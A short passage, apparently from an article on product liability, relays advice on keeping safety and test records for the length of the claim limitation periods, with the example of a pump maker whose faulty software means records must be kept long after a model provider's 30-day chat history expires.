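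Matheson advises companies to preserve evidence about safety, performance and decisions in a form they can easily retrieve. The directive's time limits for claims are a rough guide to how long. An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and loses the right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market unless proceedings have begun. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. If the pump maker sells its last unit with the faulty software in 2032, it should expect to need the test records until at least 2042, so it can't rely on a model provider's 30-day chat history.
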